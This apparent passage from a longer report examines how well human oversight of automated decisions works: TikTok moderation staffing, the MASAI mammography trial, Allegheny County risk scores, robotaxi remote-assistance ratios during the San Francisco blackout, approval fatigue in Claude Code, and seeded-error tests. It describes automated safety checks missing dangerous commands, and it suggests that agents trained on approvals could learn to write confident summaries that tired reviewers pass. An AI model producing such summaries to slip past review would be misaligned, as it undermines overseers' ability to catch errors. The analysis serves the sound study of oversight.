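Social media platforms make far more decisions than insurers or welfare agencies, and the EU requires the largest ones to publish staffing figures. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024. None specialised in Maltese or Irish, and six worked in Estonian. If each of the six worked 40 hours a week and spent 30 per cent of that time on leave, training and other activities, together they could supply 168 hours a week. That is exactly enough to keep one person on duty around the clock, with no extra cover if a rumour spreads or someone falls ill. TikTok also has moderators who aren't assigned to a language, but they can't review posts that require knowledge of Estonian.

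According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported 3,738 moderators in the first half of 2026, 41 per cent fewer than two years earlier. It removed about 104 million uploads in those six months, 94.1 per cent of them without human review. The remaining 5.9 per cent comes to about 6.1 million removals, or roughly 13 per moderator per working day.

That figure counts only removals, so it understates the workload. Moderators also review posts they leave up, and they handle appeals. Without the number of posts they review, nobody outside the company can work out the time per case. The fall in staff could mean that the software has improved, that reviewers are hurrying or that fewer posts reach them.

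The EU has tried to make such figures easier to compare by introducing a common format for platforms' reports, the first of which were due in February 2026. In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the European Commission presents these reports as a way to hold platforms accountable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports of eight platforms against 630 million entries in the EU's database of individual moderation decisions and found problems with all eight.

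The staffing figures were hard to interpret even in the new format. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without a language and gave no explanation. X reported more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, counted all its moderators as proficient in English, although only 4 per cent worked only in English. Some of Meta's moderators in languages such as Spanish and Portuguese also covered content from outside the EU, so the published number overstates the time available for European posts.

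The platforms also contradicted themselves about whether a person had taken part in a decision. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X made them on the day the content appeared.

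The reports give accuracy figures for the automated systems but not for the moderators, and these figures also need careful reading. YouTube reported 98.9 per cent accuracy for its moderation of users' content, but a recall (the share of rule-breaking content that a system catches) of 0.15 per cent. If about 1 per cent of posts break the rules, a system that flags almost nothing will be right about 99 per cent of the time. YouTube may have calculated the figure in an unusual way, but a reader who saw only the accuracy would think the system needed hardly any human help.

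None of these figures gives the time per case, the detection rate or the share of the software's decisions that moderators override.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could decide which scans need two. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, AI sent each scan to one or two radiologists according to its risk and helped them look for cancers. In the other, two radiologists read each scan without AI. About 90 per cent of the scans in the AI group went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

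Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2 per cent fewer than the 109,692 in the other group, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). That is about 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1.

A 44 per cent cut in readings does not mean that a hospital needs 44 per cent fewer radiologists, because radiologists also spend much of their time on other work, such as examining the women they recall. If a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, the 48,444 readings saved come to about 970 hours, or six months of one person's full-time work, in a trial that recruited for 20 months. The saving could be larger or smaller if the AI changes how long a reading takes.

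The most important test was whether the reduced reading led to more missed cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, compared interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
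| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20 per cent higher with AI. The rate was 12 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The AI arrangement therefore met their standard, but the result does not prove that using AI prevents interval cancers. There is stronger evidence that it finds more cancers. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it.

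These results are more encouraging than those of the mammogram experiment described earlier, in which radiologists missed more cancers after they saw the AI's verdict. Half the women in that experiment had cancer, whereas MASAI took place in ordinary screening. MASAI is also the strongest evidence among these cases because it used random assignment. However, it compared two complete arrangements and does not show how often radiologists corrected the AI, so a hospital cannot use it to estimate what share of AI errors radiologists catch.

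Studies in Denmark and Germany found similar results, though neither assigned women at random. After Denmark introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and the reading workload fell by a third. In the German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. As *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains, Germany's programme requires two radiologists to read each scan independently, so a deployer can also use AI to improve detection while keeping the same number of readers.

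MASAI doesn't support removing radiologists altogether, because at least one radiologist still read every scan. Its lead author, Jessie Gommers, made this point in AJMC. She suggested that the time saved could go to other clinical work and shorten waiting times.

### Child welfare calls in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and call workers decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016, a statistical model has helped them by using public records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will be placed outside the home is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", but the worker can still decide against it with a supervisor's approval.

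A technical fault then made it possible to study how workers responded to wrong scores. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. They studied 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, excluding those on which workers had no choice. The tool arrived about halfway through that period.

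Workers investigated 66 per cent of the cases with a "mandatory" label and overrode the label in the other 34 per cent. Where the label was a mistake, they investigated 57 per cent and overrode 43 per cent. The difference of nine percentage points is a better measure of how much they responded to the mistakes than the full 43 per cent.

The workers did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. More than half of the investigations in the underestimated cases led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15 per cent in the others. This suggests that the workers correctly judged the families' needs and were not just guessing what the model should have calculated.

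De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. The workers had listened to the call, which was not an input to the model. They had time to check the county's records, which still contained the correct information. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. New recruits who have always worked with a score might do worse, so the result may not last as experienced staff leave.

The tool showed a number without explaining it. With an explanation, a worker might have noticed a zero in the wrong place for a family with a long history, which could have exposed the fault. But an explanation might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records. The workers corrected many individual decisions but apparently didn't find the fault behind them, which is a job for someone who monitors the whole system.

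The study doesn't give the number of workers or the minutes they spent on each report. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, so it is uncertain how workers would have coped with a model that was badly wrong most of the time.

### Too few people, or something else?

The table brings the main figures together. "Unknown" means that these sources do not establish the figure.

| System | Cases | Reviewers | Time per case | Override rate | Outcome |
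|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's PxDx | Over 300,000 denials in two months | Total unknown | 1.2 seconds in internal documents; Cigna disputes the account | Unknown | Share of wrong denials unknown; lawsuits continue |
| Robodebt | Up to about 20,000 letters a week | None for most cases | None for most cases | Not applicable | Unlawful claims against some 433,000 people |
| TikTok in the EU, first half of 2026 | 104 million removals; number of reviews unknown | 3,738 | Unknown | Unknown | Accuracy of human review unknown |
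| MASAI, group with AI | About 53,000 women | One or two per scan | Unknown | Unknown | More cancers found, with 44% fewer readings |
| Allegheny County | 11,802 reports in three years | Unknown | Unknown | 34% of "mandatory" labels | Workers overrode 43% of mistaken labels |

If the documents are accurate, the most obvious problem at Cigna was a lack of time. In two months, one doctor signed ten times as many denials as Allegheny's workers had reports in the three years of the study. But the incentives caused the lack of time. Careful review would have cost more than many of the denials saved, and the scorecard tracked speed. Doubling the number of doctors would have changed little as long as nobody expected them to open a file.

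Robodebt failed for lack of review and authority. Its designers saved money by leaving out the staff who used to check each discrepancy, and the people who knew about the legal problem did not stop the scheme. The published figures on content moderation are too limited for a diagnosis. Six Estonian moderators seems too few, but this can't be confirmed without knowing how many Estonian posts they review.

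Allegheny's workers had their own information and the authority to use it, though some decisions needed a supervisor's signature. They also had less reason than most reviewers to agree with the tool. The county investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it had no capacity for more. Workers who accepted every recommendation to investigate would have had to turn away other families. At Cigna, by contrast, agreeing with the program was the fastest choice and the cheapest for the company.

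In Sweden, results were better with fewer readings, so the number of reviewers per case is a poor measure of oversight by itself. The single reader was a trained radiologist who examined the original scan, and the riskiest scans still got a second reader.

These explanations are tentative because the five systems differ in almost every respect and only MASAI had a randomly assigned comparison group. Still, none of them is a clear case where reviewers were well informed, had real authority and a reason to disagree, and failed only because there were too few of them. Before hiring more people, an organisation with poor results should check whether its reviewers can see the original evidence and what happens to them when they disagree.

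### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Organisations often know how many outputs their reviewers change, so it is tempting to judge oversight by that number. A low rate could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking it. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the share of correct outputs that reviewers overturn by mistake, then

override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

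Very different offices can have the same result. Each of these reviews 1,000 outputs and changes 20:

| Office | Wrong outputs before review | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong outputs after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, good reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Good system, misguided reviewers | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

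All three offices have an override rate of 2 per cent, but in the last one, review doubles the number of errors. So even if Cigna published its override rate, patients would not know whether its doctors catch wrongful denials. To find out, someone would have to take a sample of the denied claims, open the files and decide each claim afresh.

Even Allegheny's much higher rate was not informative until De-Arteaga and colleagues could separate the mistaken labels from the correct ones and see what happened to the families.

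### Which cases become public

Failures usually become public because someone leaks documents, sues or persuades a government to hold an inquiry. Known cases therefore overrepresent large systems with many victims, and decisions that people know about and can contest. A patient who receives a bill knows that something has happened, but a job applicant whom a recruiter never calls may not know that software was involved, so an equally careless review of applications could go unnoticed for years.

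The successes are also a biased sample. A hospital that joins a trial has motivated staff, and researchers watch its results. An organisation that expects embarrassing findings is less likely to let researchers in. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise Allegheny County for being open about its fault, and point out that such faults are common but organisations are rarely so open about them.

Which cases become public can greatly distort impressions of how often oversight fails. Suppose that oversight is nominal in 100 of 1,000 deployments and works in the other 900. If one in ten of the failures becomes public, but only one in 100 of the successes, the public hears of ten failures and nine successes. Failures then make up more than half of the known cases but only 10 per cent of all deployments. If most failures stay hidden, the known cases could just as well understate the failure rate. Five well-known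 cases can therefore show some ways oversight fails, but not how often it does. To estimate the rate, an inspector would have to examine the files of randomly chosen deployments.

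## How many vehicles or AI agents one person can supervise

Most of the reviewers described so far check decisions one at a time. Someone who oversees driverless taxis or AI agents is responsible for many machines that mostly run on their own but occasionally need help. The supervision ratio, the number of machines per person, depends on how long each machine can run alone, how long it takes to help one, and how many need help at once. The last factor is easy to overlook on an ordinary day.

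### The fan-out formula

Suppose a delivery robot runs alone for ten minutes, then stops and needs two minutes of a person's attention. While it runs, the person can give two minutes each to five other robots, so one person can supervise at most six. Research on human-robot interaction calls this maximum the fan-out:

N = T / I + 1

T is the neglect time, or how long a robot works properly without attention. I is the interaction time, or how long a person needs to get it going again. With T = 10 and I = 2, N is 6.

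The formula assumes the robots take turns needing help. Real robots stop at irregular times, so some wait while the person helps another. The table gives the average wait when one person looks after a fixed group of robots and the times vary randomly, as in the standard queueing model. The last column adds a minute to each stop for the person to work out what has happened.

| Robots per person | Average wait if help takes two minutes | Average wait if help takes three minutes |
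|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 minutes | 0.7 minutes |
| 3 | 0.8 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 4 | 1.3 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| 6 | 2.8 minutes | 6.4 minutes |

When one person supervises six robots and each stop takes two minutes of help, a robot waits longer for help than the help itself takes, and only about four robots are running at a time instead of the five the formula predicts. If the deployer wants an average wait of less than a minute, one person can supervise three robots. If the person needs an extra minute to understand each stop, that number falls to two, although the formula still gives four.

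That extra minute probably grows with the number of robots, because the person has had longer to forget what each one was doing. The formula also assumes that a robot stops and signals when it needs help. If the person has to spot problems themselves, they must keep checking robots that are running well, so they can supervise even fewer. The Chinese guidelines described earlier, for example, allow three driverless taxis per safety officer, though according to Human Progress, China has since loosened that requirement.

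### Estimates for trucks and cars

One person can supervise from about two to several thousand vehicles, depending on what that person does. The number is lowest when the person drives the vehicles remotely. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) simulates a Dutch control centre whose operators drive every trip remotely. An operator can take another truck only while the first one is loading or unloading, so the neglect time is the time the truck spends at the dock.

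The centre never needed more than 0.6 operators per truck (about 1.7 trucks per operator) to avoid delays. If firms accepted small delays, 0.4 operators per truck (2.5 trucks per operator) was enough in some cases. Madadi and colleagues equate this to saving 40 to 60 per cent of driving labour. But the simulation leaves out drivers' other work, such as helping to unload, which somebody at the dock would have to take over.

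*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) describes an estimate for all driving in the United States. It assumes that each automated vehicle needs help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018, and that help takes five minutes. Under these assumptions, the fan-out formula gives 4,765 vehicles per person. By the Erlang C formula, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support the whole country.

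Disengagement rates from test drives are a poor guide to how often a commercial robotaxi requests help, since it may also send requests when it could have continued on its own. But Goodall's main point, that staffing for average demand leaves too few operators when many vehicles need help at once, holds whatever the average is. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at a typical moment. If something stopped them all, there would be almost eight vehicles for every remote operator in the country, including those off duty.

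### What robotaxi companies disclose

In early 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other American companies answered questions from Senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Only Waymo said how many people were on duty.

| Company | What remote staff do | What the letter discloses about staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions from cars and suggest paths; a senior team deals with collisions and the police | About 70 on duty for over 3,000 vehicles |
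| Zoox | Monitor the fleet and advise cars that ask | No headcount; fewer robotaxis available when staff are too busy |
| Tesla | Advise cars, change their path and, as a last resort, drive them at up to 10 mph | No headcount; about 7.5 hours of active work a shift |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | "A relatively small number"; a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
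| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | No headcount; about 60 days of training |
| Aurora | Advise driverless trucks | No headcount; 12-hour shifts |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured advice | No headcount |

Waymo's figures come to about 43 vehicles per agent. The ratio on the road is lower because some of the fleet is always charging or parked. The 43-to-1 figure also differs from a usual supervision ratio because no agent has a fixed group of cars. An agent answers one request, typically in seconds, and returns to a shared pool. The car keeps driving itself while it waits, and according to Waymo's letter, it usually resolves the problem before the agent answers.

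The ratio shows that Waymo doesn't have a human driver or a constant watcher for each car, but we can infer much less from it about how often the cars request help. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips. If a request took 30 seconds and agents were busy half the time, they could answer nearly two requests per trip. The ratio is therefore weak support for Human Progress's claim that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human help.

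An outsider would need to know how often the cars request help to settle the question. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often staff help their cars. Waymo calls this information a trade secret. It says that it plans staffing from request rates by city and time of day, and that requests per mile have fallen. The concern about competitors has some merit, but a company could still give the figures to a regulator in confidence.

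Cars do not always reject dangerous advice, although the companies say they will, so the quality of remote help still matters. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Raising the supervision ratio by spending less time on each request could therefore affect safety as well as waiting times.

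### Requests that arrive in batches

The standard staffing formulas assume that requests arrive independently. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) studies a remote support centre where requests arrive in large batches. In its example, a car that predicts trouble reports its situation to the centre, software simulates several ways the next moments could unfold, and a different person gives an instruction for each. One car therefore briefly occupies many people at once.

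If a request creates ten tasks that must all start immediately, the centre needs at least ten people free, even if the average workload would keep only one busy. For larger centres, the square-root staffing rule from earlier needs a correction. If a is the offered load and each batch contains b tasks of randomly varying length, the number of people needed at any moment typically varies by about

√(a × (b + 1) / 2)

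When b is 1, this equals the square root of the load. With a load of 50 and the same service level as before (β = 1), the centre needs about 57 people if each request contains one task and about 67 if each contains ten.

Larger centres usually need proportionally less spare capacity, but not when they grow because batches get larger. If the load rises from 50 to 500 because each batch has 100 tasks instead of ten, the centre needs about 659 people, almost ten times as many as before. With independent requests, it would need about 522. Daw and colleagues prove more generally that the workload still jumps with each batch and drains between batches, however large the centre becomes.

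They conclude that remote centres are still substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car, because a safety driver is occupied even when nothing happens. That is plausible on ordinary days, but a batch of requests can also come from many cars meeting the same problem, and its size then grows with the fleet. A company that triples its cars in one city should expect a city-wide fault to produce about three times as many requests, so it cannot count on the usual economies of scale that day.

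### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of the intersection.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the slow replies added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

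A centre that seems well staffed can be overwhelmed when many cars ask for help at once. Suppose a car drives for an hour between requests and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The fan-out, or the number of cars one person can handle, is 121. A person with only 40 cars is busy a third of the time, but if all 40 ask at once, the last one waits 19.5 minutes. To start on every request within a minute, the company would need 14 people instead of one, and on a normal day they would have almost nothing to do.

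Waymo's representatives gave the same explanation at a city hearing in March 2026. According to The Voice of San Francisco, they said the cars handled the first dark intersections, then sent more and more requests as the evening went on, until some stood still waiting for a reply. The added detail still comes from the company, not from an independent check of what happened inside the support centre.

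City officials reported consequences that Waymo's first account left out. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and waited 53 minutes in at least one case. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests, according to SFCTA, the city's transport authority. People who needed to move stopped cars therefore had trouble reaching the company when the most cars needed moving.

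The total number of stalled cars is still not public. Waymo told state regulators that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo largely repeated its earlier statement when the regulators asked for more. The count of 7,000 crossings does not provide this total because it leaves out the cars that failed to cross, and it also leaves out how long the others waited.

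A first-come, first-served queue may also be the wrong way to clear such a backlog. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis blocked others, so certain cars had to move first. An agent who sees only one car at a time may release the car at the back of the jam before the cars blocking it. Looking at the whole street is a different job and needs its own staff in an emergency.

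Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. It introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was small, and is now giving cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo has also hired more people for surges, but could not tell the city's supervisors how many. Fewer checks should prevent the same backlog, but they also remove human judgement that Waymo once thought worth having. Waymo hasn't published how often the agents' answers corrected the cars, so it is unclear whether this is an improvement.

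When staff are busy, Zoox makes fewer robotaxis available, which limits the demand on staff without dropping any checks. This works best if the company acts early, because it can't immediately withdraw cars that are already carrying passengers. Aurora's trucks instead carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers. That protects a single truck well, but hundreds of vehicles stopped in a city can block an ambulance even if each one stopped safely.

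### Approval fatigue

Software agents can produce a surge of approval requests during routine work. A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and may ask permission before each risky step. After many such requests, people stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the wider problem as oversight saturation, in which agents act faster than people can review. The activity grows with the number of agents, and nothing visibly fails at first.

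Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 per cent. A high approval rate could simply mean that nearly all the commands are safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. While they worked on coding tasks, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

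The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6 per cent of the time. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline fits approval fatigue, but some of it may occur because people who click quickly also get through more requests. An automated check that reads each command blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

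These testers would have added little to the automated check. They caught six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, so the two together would have blocked 89.6 per cent of dangerous commands instead of 89 per cent. If the testers' errors had been independent of the software's, the testers would have caught about 16.

Anthropic sells the product and had reasons to want this result. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so a developer working on a company's live database might be more careful. But the test used clearly dangerous commands, and developers also have to judge subtler ones. The test is strong evidence that routine clicking gives poor protection, but weaker evidence about what an attentive expert would catch.

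### How developers supervise agents in practice

Experienced developers do more to oversee AI agents than answer permission requests. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, watching it run and reviewing the result. The first two can prevent errors, and they happen before the agent has produced much work to review.

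The same developers take shortcuts. Some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct, which saves time but misses any errors the tests do not cover. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' company, and all were regular users, so the study gives no estimate of how common each practice is. Less experienced people may well find supervision harder.

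Direct data on how much time supervision takes are scarce. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, but this includes giving instructions and other work. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki of another Anthropic report, the agent works for a median of 45 seconds before it hands back to the user. If the user needs another 45 seconds to read the result and reply, one person can supervise only two agents at once, a fan-out of two.

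The longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026. If reviewing such a turn took five minutes, one person could supervise ten agents. But an agent can write a great deal of code in 45 minutes, and if proper review also took 45 minutes, one person could supervise only two. Longer runs let one person supervise more agents only if review time grows more slowly than run time. Shortcuts such as trusting the tests can easily make this seem true when it isn't.

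### Approving every action or stepping in when needed

Many users stop approving each action as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code act without individual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. According to the summary on jc-aiwiki, this rises to over 40 per cent among people with at least 750 sessions, while the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5 to about 9 per cent. The increase in interruptions suggests that at least some experienced users are still watching, but it does not establish that they interrupt at the right moments.

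When agents ask for approval less often, the person supervising them can spend more time on each request. Suppose an agent makes 60 requests an hour and the person spends ten seconds on each. That takes ten minutes an hour, so one person could in theory supervise six such agents. If each agent made only five requests an hour, the same person could still supervise six and spend two minutes on each request, which is long enough to read the command and consider what it would do.

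*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with every request. It finds that asking more often can be less safe, and that the safest rate is lower than asking about everything. These results come from a model, not a study of people, but the reasoning is easy to check with the testers' detection rates.

A person who sees every request in a long session might catch 5 per cent of the dangerous commands, while one who sees only a few requests might catch 17 per cent of the dangerous commands among them. In that case, showing the person fewer requests catches more dangerous commands overall if those requests include more than 5/17, or about 29 per cent, of the dangerous commands. A reasonable filter should manage that, but the person would still catch at most 17 per cent of all dangerous commands. Seeing fewer requests removes some of the fatigue, but reviewers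 also need enough time and information to judge each one.

How the agent asks for approval also seems to matter. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. They probably reject some plans because they want something different, not because the plans are dangerous, but they evidently do read them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly recommends that the agent complete a sensible unit of work and then show all its changes together. This suits work that the user can undo, but the review comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

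### The risk of removing oversight

When an agent asks fewer questions, it can also end up with nobody overseeing it. Every action that the filter allows takes effect without anyone seeing it, and the filter in Anthropic's experiment allowed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. The user has no queue of unreviewed actions that would show what was missed. Managers may also use the attention saved to give each person more agents instead of improving reviews. Anthropic promotes automatic approval partly by saying that business customers who use it propose about 25 per cent more code changes.

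Among sessions from real use that a safety system had already flagged, Anthropic found serious unintended harm in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. The difference supports the switch, but the evidence is limited because the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions, a model graded the harm, and the groups may have differed in ways other than the approval method.

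Mitchell and colleagues object that, in the longer term, "oversight degrades the overseer". People who stop doing a task lose the skill they need to judge it, and beginners may never acquire it. When an agent needs help, the person has not followed its work and is out of practice. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after the automated check blocks three actions in a row, so the user takes over after something has gone wrong.

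Training agents on users' approvals could make this worse. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and a separate overseer who does not benefit from the agent's output. All of these take staff time, so a supervision ratio that looks affordable may not be once that time is counted.

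One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people read what a search engine returns, but with an agent they must authorise actions in the middle of a plan they may not have followed. The rise in interruptions among experienced users gives the objection some support. Evidence of lost skills counts against it, but much of that evidence comes from people who use AI for their own work, and it does not establish how quickly a full-time overseer's skills would decline.

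The case for fewer approval requests is stronger, provided that the deployer doesn't treat all actions alike. An automated check can handle routine steps that are easy to undo, with a person reviewing the finished work. Deleting data, sending money or changing a live system should still need a person's approval. Anthropic itself recommends careful human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and says that the automated check is no substitute for it.

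The deployer can then base the supervision ratio on the approvals that remain. If each agent needs three approvals an hour and a proper review takes five minutes, one person can supervise at most four agents. If the approvals are urgent or tend to arrive together, the ratio has to be lower.

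## How to test whether oversight works and adjust staffing

Every caseload and supervision ratio depends on an estimate of how many errors people catch, which an organisation can measure instead of guessing. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that 84 per cent of UK organisations that have adopted AI say they check its outputs and 67 per cent report significant checking, but these figures cover whether and how much organisations check, not how many errors they find. Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of gathering evidence that could expose a fault.

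### Seeded errors step by step

Seeded errors give the most direct measure of the detection rate, and other sectors already use them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) explains that US airport security inserts images of weapons into screeners' live X-ray images, and that American clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside real patients' samples.

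The office that sends 480 of its 4,800 daily cases to reviewers would start by collecting realistic wrong outputs, preferably its own past errors found through complaints, appeals and random checks. Invented errors are harder to get right. Litvak began with a list of 62 types of error, but AI models found the first set of planted errors too easily. Making better ones required deleting information from the papers. The office could similarly take a correct refusal and remove the payslip that justified it. *Counting the Bandages* used subtle substitutions, such as a figure from the wrong period or from another company. A second expert should confirm that each test output is wrong.

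The measured detection rate also depends on the mix of errors in the test. Suppose reviewers catch 90 per cent of arithmetic mistakes and 40 per cent of cases with missing evidence. A test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 65 per cent. If four fifths of the AI system's real errors involve missing evidence and the rest are arithmetic mistakes, the true rate is 50 per cent.

The office then gives the test cases the same format as real ones and spreads them across reviewers, days and times of day. Someone outside the review team keeps the list of test cases. If reviewers approve a seeded error, it must not affect anyone, so the office should use copies of closed cases under invented names and have its software block every listed case from being sent out. It should also exclude the tests from its override statistics and any data that trains the AI.

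The office counts a seeded error as caught only if the reviewer corrects it or passes it to someone who does, so noticing the error but approving the output counts as a miss. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for measuring oversight of AI that writes and tests software, recommends adding matched cases with no error. Without them, a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

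This procedure tests only the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues propose placing flaws throughout an AI system's activity and counting those that neither the automated monitors nor the reviewers catch. In such a test, the office would catch only 42 per cent of errors, because 60 per cent reach reviewers, who correct 70 per cent of those. The office would need to use past errors with their original confidence scores, because an invented output has no real score to which the referral rule can be applied. Pistillo and colleagues say that no one has published a comparable test of the people who review AI agents' work inside the leading AI companies.

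### How much a result proves

Suppose the office plants 50 seeded errors and reviewers correct 35, or 70 per cent. With a different 50, they might have corrected 31 or 39. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

[x + z²/2n ± z√(x(1 − x)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here x is the share caught, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. If reviewers catch 35 out of 50, the interval runs from about 56 to 81 per cent. If they catch 140 out of 200, it runs from about 63 to 76 per cent, so four times as many tests make it about half as wide. The formula assumes that the tests are independent, so it doesn't apply to fifty copies of the same mistake, which would reveal little more than one copy.

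Even if reviewers catch all 60 seeded errors, their true miss rate could be as high as about 5 per cent, because reviewers who miss one error in 20 would still catch 60 in a row about 5 per cent of the time. As with the search for rare faults, the upper limit on the miss rate after n tests with no misses is roughly 3/n.

Results for individual reviewers are much less certain. If the office's ten employees share 50 tests, each gets five. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of errors in the long run has a 16 per cent chance of catching two or fewer out of five. Even if all ten are this good, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of them will do that badly.

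Ten tests a day would give the office 200 in a month and add about 2 per cent to the reviewers' work. The office would need about 350 tests before the change and 350 after it to distinguish a 70 per cent detection rate from a 60 per cent rate fairly reliably.

### Mystery shopping

The ICO suggests mystery shopping, a variant that gives misleading information to reviewers who disagree with the AI, but it doesn't explain how to present that information. One way would be to wait until a reviewer overturns a planted wrongful refusal, then show them a false note saying the applicant's income is above the limit. A good reviewer would check the payslip and overturn the refusal again.

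Unlike seeded errors, which test whether reviewers find a mistake, this exercise tests whether they stick to a correct judgement under pressure. The physicians in the heart sound experiment often failed to. But a reviewer who never changes their mind would also pass, so some of the notes should be true. The office should explain the exercise to reviewers afterwards, or they may start to distrust genuine information.

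### Objections to testing reviewers

Staff may see the tests as traps, especially if managers use them to discipline people. The office should announce that it will run tests, but not when, and report results for the team as a whole. Individual results are too uncertain to justify discipline, though several months of poor results could justify extra training.

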